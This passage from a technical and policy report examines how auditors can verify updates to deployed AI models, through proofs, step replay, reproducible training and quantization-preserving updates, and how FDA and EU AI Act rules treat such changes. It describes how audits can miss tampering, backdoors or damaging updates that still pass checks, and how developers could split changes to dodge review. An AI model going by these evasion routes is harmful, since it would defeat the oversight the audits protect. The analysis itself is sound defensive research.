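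Verifying a proof took 1.9 to 3.7 seconds, which is fast compared with proving but, for the 3-billion-parameter model, about twice as long as the training step. An auditor with access to the data could repeat the step in less time, so the benefit of the proof is secrecy. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports shorter times for a system that also ties the training to a declared dataset. Proving a step took 16.8 to 31.2 seconds for adapters of rank 8 and 16, and verifying the final proof took less than 0.2 seconds.

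VeriLoRA covers a simple case, in which the adapters change only one matrix in each attention layer and the proof is of plain gradient steps. Developers usually train adapters with optimizers such as AdamW, which keep running averages of past gradients, and a proof would have to cover those averages too.

### Replaying a random sample of steps

ReplayAudit takes much less computation, but the auditor sees the data and checks only part of the run. The provider commits to the base model, data and settings, then records a fingerprint of each training step. Every few steps, it also saves a checkpoint with everything needed to resume training, including the optimizer's running averages and the position in the data. The auditor draws steps at random only after the provider has finished training and sealed the record. For each step drawn, she loads the nearest earlier checkpoint, repeats the training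 up to that step and requires every bit to match.

Xia and colleagues tested this on 100 steps of adapter training with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. They planted a false loss report, a false report of the size of an update, and a skipped update. The audit sampled ten steps, accepted the first seven and rejected the eighth, where the reported update size was zero but the recomputed size was 0.085. Training took 363 seconds and the audit about 145, but the audit stopped at the first rejection, so checking all ten steps would have taken longer. The audit found the other two faults only when the team directed it to them.

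Exact matching requires the same type of GPU and the same software. Under those conditions, the team reproduced all 2,100 steps they tested on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The required settings and recording slowed training of the 7-billion-parameter model by 13% to 50%, depending on text length.

An auditor who samples steps at random is more likely to detect widespread cheating than a single planted change. If a provider tampers with ten steps out of 200, an auditor who draws ten has a 41% chance of drawing at least one of them. If the provider tampers with only one step, the chance is 5%, and she would have to draw 180 steps to raise it to 90%. Replaying the steps that lead up to each drawn one improves these odds. Penalties can partly make up for a low chance of detection, but at 5%, a provider who cheats loses on average only if the penalty is more than 19 times the gain.

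The auditor can also concentrate on steps where the reported loss or update size looks unusual. When the provider had quadrupled the learning rate at some steps, this targeting cut the time for a complete audit by 49% or 67% with the same chance of drawing a bad step. When the provider had skipped updates, this targeting increased the time by 38%, because those steps didn't look unusual. The team chose the sample sizes knowing where the faults were, which a real auditor wouldn't know.

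### A run that anyone can replay

Auditors don't need matching hardware to check the training of OPEN-1B, a language model with 1.61 billion parameters. They can reproduce any of its 80,957 training steps bit for bit on Nvidia GPUs, ordinary processors or Apple computers. The company Gensyn trained the model from scratch on 400 billion tokens, using 48 GPUs for 29.5 days.

To achieve this, Donaghy and colleagues fixed the order of every addition and prevented processors from merging a multiplication and an addition into one operation, because the merged operation rounds differently. They also made each random number depend only on a seed and the number's position in the sequence, and kept the order of the training data the same however many machines take part.

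Training was about five times slower than with optimized standard software, or nearly seven times slower with a fingerprint computed at every step. Partly for this reason, the model was trained on a tenth as many tokens as OLMo 2 1B, a comparable open model, and scored lower on average across a set of benchmarks (25.4 against 31.9).

On one of the training GPUs, replaying a typical step would take about 15 minutes, and replaying the whole run would take about 2.4 years. Donaghy and colleagues therefore want many auditors to certify different steps. An update is usually much smaller than a full training run. Replaying the fine-tuning of a model of this size on 10 million tokens would take about half an hour on the same GPU, so one auditor could check every step.

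A complete replay would show that nobody had used undisclosed data, including data meant to plant a backdoor. It would not remove biases that come from the disclosed data, as Donaghy and colleagues acknowledge. They also describe their library of reproducible operations as proprietary, so auditors may have to rely on software from the company whose work they are checking.

A developer can instead keep a log, which takes much less computation. Each entry contains a fingerprint of the one before, so nobody can alter an old entry unnoticed. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AuditableLLM*, added such a log to adapter training. It added 3.4 milliseconds per step, which slowed training by 5.7%. They assume that the developer follows the agreed procedure. The log would not expose a dishonest developer who wrote a false entry in the first place.

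### Updates that leave the shipped file unchanged

An auditor can also check an update's relation to the incumbent without knowing anything about training. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026) do this in *In-Cell Learning* for models whose weights have been rounded to 4 bits. The model file stores one of 16 codes for each weight and a shared scale for each block of weights. Many values round to the same code, and together they form that code's cell.

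Suppose neighboring codes stand for 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Every value between 0.25 and 0.35 then rounds to 0.3, so an update can move the weight from 0.3 to 0.34 without changing its code. The method adds

M · tanh(s · BAᵀ)

to the stored weights, where A and B are thin trained matrices, s is a constant and M is each weight's distance to the nearer edge of its cell, less a small safety margin. Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, no weight can leave its cell, apart from rare rounding problems.

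The auditor rounds the updated weights again, using the scales in the shipped file, and compares the resulting codes with the originals. In the largest test, all 24 billion constrained weights in a 27-billion-parameter model rounded to their original codes. Liu and colleagues report failures only in two long series of updates, with one weight out of 1.4 billion failing in each. The auditor has to check the scales as well as the codes, because changing a scale changes the model but not the codes.

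The update comes as a separate file of 0.1 to 0.4 GB for models with 27 to 31 billion parameters, and discarding it restores the shipped model exactly. Developers can also reverse other updates by removing a separate adapter or by restoring a saved copy of the old weights, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. In-cell updates are most useful where many devices already hold the same 4-bit file, because the devices can drop an update without downloading the model again.

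On published 4-bit models, the updates stored 83% to 99% of a collection of real facts, but they can also do damage that the check doesn't detect. After six updates to an 8-billion-parameter model, every code still matched, but the model's score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages, had fallen by 13.7 points. In another experiment, the team took the weights from a failed training run and moved each one back into its cell. The resulting model passed the check, but its perplexity on ordinary text was about 2.1 million, compared with about 11 for the original model.

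Liu and colleagues describe their method as "a stable referent for a re-evaluation, not a substitute for one." They note that attackers have used the same gaps between codes to make a model behave differently before and after rounding. They argue that an audit would catch a hidden update, because storing a collection of facts lowered the model's HellaSwag score by seven points. But a backdoor that affects only a few inputs might have a much smaller effect on such a test.

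The space for updates also runs out. When a 1.7-billion-parameter model was updated repeatedly, each update typically used 15% to 22% of the remaining space. The developer can restore the space by rounding the updated weights into a new 4-bit file, but that file is a new release with a new fingerprint, so auditors would have to start again from it. The rounding also lowered average test scores by about 0.8 points.

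### What the developer has to disclose

Developers may be unwilling to show an auditor their weights or training data, and the methods differ greatly in what they require.

| Method | What the auditor sees | What can stay private |
|---|---|---|
| Equation for a refitted head, with examples | Frozen network, training examples, labels, λ and head | Nothing used in the fit |
| Same equation, with only the two sums | ΦᵀΦ, ΦᵀY, λ and head | The frozen network and individual examples |
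| VeriLoRA | Commitments and proofs | Base weights, adapter, intermediate values and training data |
| ReplayAudit | Settings, all reported losses and update sizes, and the checkpoints and data for replayed steps | Data and checkpoints that no replay needs |
| OPEN-1B | All data, code and step fingerprints, with checkpoints every 100 steps | Nothing about the data or training steps |
| AuditableLLM | Linked fingerprints of the log entries | Model internals and raw logs |
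| In-Cell Learning | Shipped codes and scales, and the updated weights | Training data |

Greater privacy limits what the auditor can find out. If she receives only the two sums, she can confirm that the head solves the equation but not that the sums came from the declared examples. With VeriLoRA, she can confirm that some committed data produced the adapter, but she can't read the data to see whether it teaches the model to flatter users. A trusted third party could inspect the data and publish its fingerprint, and the developer could then prove that the training used data with that fingerprint.

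Closed-form updates could make private proofs easier. Once the features are fixed, the equation for a head involves only additions and multiplications, which the matrix part of VeriLoRA already handles. The developer would still have to prove that the frozen network produced those features, which means proving one forward pass per training example but no backward passes. She could reuse the proved features for later updates as long as the network stayed frozen.

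## Do the rules for changing deployed AI systems call for this kind of evidence?

The rules on changing deployed AI systems mostly require a developer to plan the change, test it, and show that the product is still safe and lawful. They treat a refitted head the same as an adapter trained by gradient descent. A formula or a leakage certificate could still supply part of the evidence, because it can show exactly what changed and whether the developer kept to the plan, but it can't show how the change affects patients or job applicants.

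### Change plans for medical devices in the United States

In the United States, manufacturers need authorization from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell most AI medical devices, and a significant change to a device normally needs a new application. A manufacturer can include a predetermined change control plan in its original application and, if the FDA authorizes the plan, make the modifications it describes without applying again. The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan describe the intended modifications, set out the methods for developing, validating and implementing them, and assess their impact. Some changes still need a new application, and the guidance explains which (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

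The FDA accepted such plans before it wrote the guidance. In February 2020 it authorized Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff take ultrasound images of the heart, along with a plan for later modifications.

An analytic update would suit this kind of plan. Suppose a chest X-ray classifier has a frozen network and a ridge head, and its manufacturer wants to refit the head every three months as new scans arrive. The description of modifications could be exact: only the head changes, and its weights are the ridge solution for the old and new scans with a stated λ. The protocol could include an outside check of the fit, which takes little computation. For the impact assessment, the manufacturer could store the features of past scans and count the decisions that each new head changes.

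That count doesn't show whether the new decisions are better. Suppose 50 of 10,000 scans show a cancer, and the current model finds 45 of them. An update that changes 20 decisions, or 0.2%, could make the model miss 20 of those 45 cancers, reducing the share it finds from 90% to 50%. An equally small update could find the five missed cancers and remove 15 false alarms. The manufacturer needs confirmed diagnoses to tell the two updates apart. Even the better update helps patients only if doctors act on its results, and only evidence from clinical use can show whether they do.

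### Planned changes under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as tools that screen job applicants and many medical devices. The requirements cover matters such as data governance, accuracy and human oversight. Before releasing a system, its provider must show in a conformity assessment that the system meets them. Article 43(4), reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 43*, requires a new assessment for a "substantial modification". However, changes to a system that continues to learn after release don't count as substantial if the provider determined them at the first assessment and included them in the technical documentation.

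The think tank CERRE explains when a change counts as a substantial modification in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), part of a series to which companies including Apple and Microsoft gave support or input. The change must not have been foreseen or planned in the first assessment, and it must either affect compliance with the requirements or alter the system's intended purpose. The exception for learning systems seems meant for automatic learning, since the European Commission's *Recital 128* refers to systems "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". A head that the provider refits by hand four times a year may not qualify. But the general definition already excludes planned changes, and CERRE thinks an update under a pre-declared change control plan would probably fall outside it.

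The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the Act's timetable when it took effect on July 27, 2026, but left Article 43(4) as it was. The high-risk requirements now start on December 2, 2027, for uses such as hiring and education, and on August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The technical standards are late. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing its guidelines on substantial modification, so providers don't yet know how precisely they must describe a planned change.

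For most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists, including hiring, the provider assesses its own system without an outside body. The FDA, by contrast, reviews a change plan before accepting it. A calculation that outsiders can repeat would therefore add more under the Act than at the FDA, provided the company lets them see the inputs.

CERRE's examples show how much of the legal question lies outside the model's weights. In one, a company retrains its hiring tool on the latest twelve months of applications, and the tool's performance shifts slightly across demographic groups. If the retraining only refits a head, the company can list every past applicant whose ranking would change, but it still has to find out whether the new rankings are fair to each group. In a variant, the personnel department uses the vendor's settings to change how much each ranking criterion counts and to lower the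 shortlist cut-off. This changes who is shortlisted but not the code or training data, so an audit of how the model was trained would not detect the change.

In another example, a hospital links four AI systems from different vendors. System A estimates each patient's surgical risk. System C monitors patients after surgery and sets its alarm thresholds by A's risk class, with looser thresholds for low-risk patients. A's vendor then recalibrates it under a change plan, and its predictions for elderly patients improve. But C's vendor tuned the alarms to A's old scores. A patient whom A used to class as high-risk may now get the looser threshold and a later alarm, though nobody has changed C. A leakage certificate for A would miss this effect because it covers only A's own outputs. To find the effect, someone would have to run past patients' records through the whole chain, which requires access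 to all four products.

A formula is more useful for showing what an update hasn't changed. CERRE points to the Blue Guide, the Commission's guide to EU product rules, under which a manufacturer doesn't have to repeat tests on aspects of a product that a modification doesn't affect. Suppose the X-ray network has separate yes-or-no outputs for pneumonia and for fractures, and the manufacturer refits only the fracture output. The pneumonia scores are then identical for every possible scan, and nobody needs a sample of patients to establish that. The Blue Guide isn't binding law, and the AI Act's regulators may apply it differently, but this is where the existing rules most closely match what an exact calculation can show.

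An outsider who wants to make such calculations needs access to the model. A customer who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its new provider, with a provider's duties. The Omnibus requires the original provider to supply technical documentation, information on known failure modes and targeted access for testing, unless that provider has clearly said its system is not to be turned into a high-risk one. The regulation doesn't list weights or stored features, which the customer would need to recompute a head.

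### Compute, capability and elapsed time

For general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots, the EU measures change mainly by computing power, as the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain. According to the copy that PPC Land (2025) published, anything a provider does to its own model after the main training run is part of the same model's lifecycle, so even a large update doesn't create a new model. If the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, the provider must assess that risk continuously, and may need to do so more thoroughly at regular intervals and before key decisions. That general duty would cover an update like the one OpenAI withdrew from GPT-4o in 2025, but the provider would have no threshold for deciding whether the update needed a fresh assessment.

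Different rules apply to a company that modifies someone else's model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the company takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. Even then, it has to document only what it changed and the new training data. According to the law firm Freshfields, if the company can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others. The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and it has been able to impose fines since August 2, 2026.

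Compute is a poor measure of how far an update changes behavior. The insecure-code experiments described earlier used 6,000 examples. If each has about 500 tokens, training a 32-billion-parameter model on them once takes roughly 6 × 10¹⁷ operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. The lower of the two fallback thresholds is more than 50,000 times as high. Closed-form edits would also fall far below it, whether they corrected one fact or broke the whole model. The threshold is also meant to spare small companies the paperwork required of model developers.

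Developers have used similar measures in their own safety frameworks. Anthropic's October 2024 policy called for a comprehensive assessment when a model had four times the last assessed model's effective compute, which counts better algorithms as extra computing power, or after six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. Anthropic used months because it had no metric for estimating the effect of those improvements more precisely. Under its May 2024 framework, Google DeepMind aimed to evaluate its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. OpenAI's April 2025 framework was based on capability instead, and covered incremental updates that brought unexpectedly significant gains.

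None of these versions took into account the mathematical form of an update. They also covered dangerous capabilities, such as help with building weapons, so a model that only became more flattering would not have triggered them. No known method bounds such a capability from the weights of a large model, so a calculated limit on an update's effect could not have supplied the metric that Anthropic lacked.

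### What providers' changelogs reveal

An article on the OECD's AI policy site, *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*, proposes matching the level of review to the kind of update. It draws on research for The Future Society, a nonprofit, and gives its authors' views, not the OECD's. They analyzed 143 changelogs that Anthropic, DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI published between October 2023 and January 2025, and sorted the updates into eight types. By their count, 61.1% of the updates could increase systemic risk, and 4.8% focused on safety and security. Updated models scored an average of 10.2% higher than the original versions on graduate-level questions and 32.3% higher on mathematical reasoning.

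The 61.1% covers updates that could raise risk through new features, greater capability or wider deployment, and is not a measure of harm. Some of the article's examples, such as web search in Mistral's chatbot and the launch of Google's Gemini app on iPhones, could have been made without changing any weights. Restricting weight changes to analytic forms would not affect updates made that way.

Under one proposal, updates that expand capabilities, add features or bring a model to new platforms should trigger a comprehensive risk assessment. Minor performance improvements and updates to developer tools could get a simplified assessment or none, and regulators should encourage safety improvements. The proposal also includes clear thresholds, standard documentation for every change, and monitoring of how behavior changes over time. It cites as a precedent the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose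 models, which sometimes allows a model derived from an already assessed one to rely on the earlier assessment.

Sorting updates is difficult because it has to happen before anyone knows their effects. A changelog contains only what the developer noticed and chose to publish. OpenAI might well have listed its GPT-4o update as a minor improvement. The authors recognize the risk that updates could "sneak in" large gains in capability without proper review, and they propose better definitions and measurement to address it. Measuring leakage could help catch updates that developers wrongly describe as minor.

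### Should bounded updates get a lighter review?

The best argument for a lighter review is that a full one discourages small corrections. If every change takes months of paperwork, a developer will leave known errors in place or save up many changes for one large release. Problems in large releases are harder to diagnose, as the GPT-4o update showed. A lighter review for bounded changes would encourage developers to release them one at a time.

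How much of the review such evidence could replace depends on what each rule is asking for.

| What the rules ask about | What a formula, bound or certificate can supply | What needs other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| FDA: planned modifications and protocol | An exact rule for the new weights, and a check that the manufacturer followed it | Whether the test patients resemble future ones |
| FDA: impact | Which decisions changed on past cases | Whether they improved, and what doctors did with them |
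| EU: changes planned at the first assessment | Proof that the update stayed within the documented limits | Whether those limits were safe |
| EU: compliance with the requirements | Proof that certain outputs can't have changed | Fairness between groups, and whether human oversight still works |
| EU: intended purpose | Nothing | How people use the system |
| EU: systemic risk of general-purpose models | Little at present | Tests of dangerous capabilities and misuse |

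The main objection is that developers would label changes as small to avoid scrutiny. CERRE observes that providers can already choose strategically how broadly to define the first assessment. A provider that describes its planned changes loosely enough can make almost any update fit the description, just as a developer can reduce leakage to zero by declaring all traffic in scope. Developers could also get around a per-update limit by splitting a large change into smaller ones. Unless regulators add them up, four modifications that each use a quarter of the original training compute would all stay below the one-third threshold, even though together they use as much compute as the original training.

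The Omnibus gives some providers another reason to call a change small. A high-risk system already on the market when the new requirements begin is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, regardless. The provider of an old hiring tool could avoid the requirements indefinitely by presenting every update as minor.

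A regulator could reduce these risks by basing eligibility for the lighter review on measured results instead of the update's form. The developer would declare the scope in advance, state how much traffic it covers, and certify low leakage outside it, with separate limits for groups such as older patients. The developer would compare each update with the last fully assessed version, so that it would gain nothing by splitting a change into parts. Changes inside the scope would still need evidence that they were improvements. CERRE accepts quantitative thresholds for substantial modifications if they are feasible and don't interfere with technological neutrality, the principle that rules shouldn't favor one technique over another. A limit on leakage would meet the neutrality condition more easily than an exemption for closed-form edits.

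The AI Act can also apply to collecting the evidence, because it exempts testing before release but not "testing in real-world conditions". Providers of high-risk systems can use a regulated procedure for such tests, but CERRE finds no equivalent for general-purpose models. An auditor can measure leakage by running the candidate model on logged inputs without showing its answers to anyone, which should be easier to justify than an A/B test on users.

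The lighter review would be available mainly to systems that make distinct decisions, such as sorting scans or ranking applicants. Developers of general-purpose chatbots couldn't yet obtain the certificate for open-ended conversation. The rules for their models are also the least specific about which updates need a new assessment.
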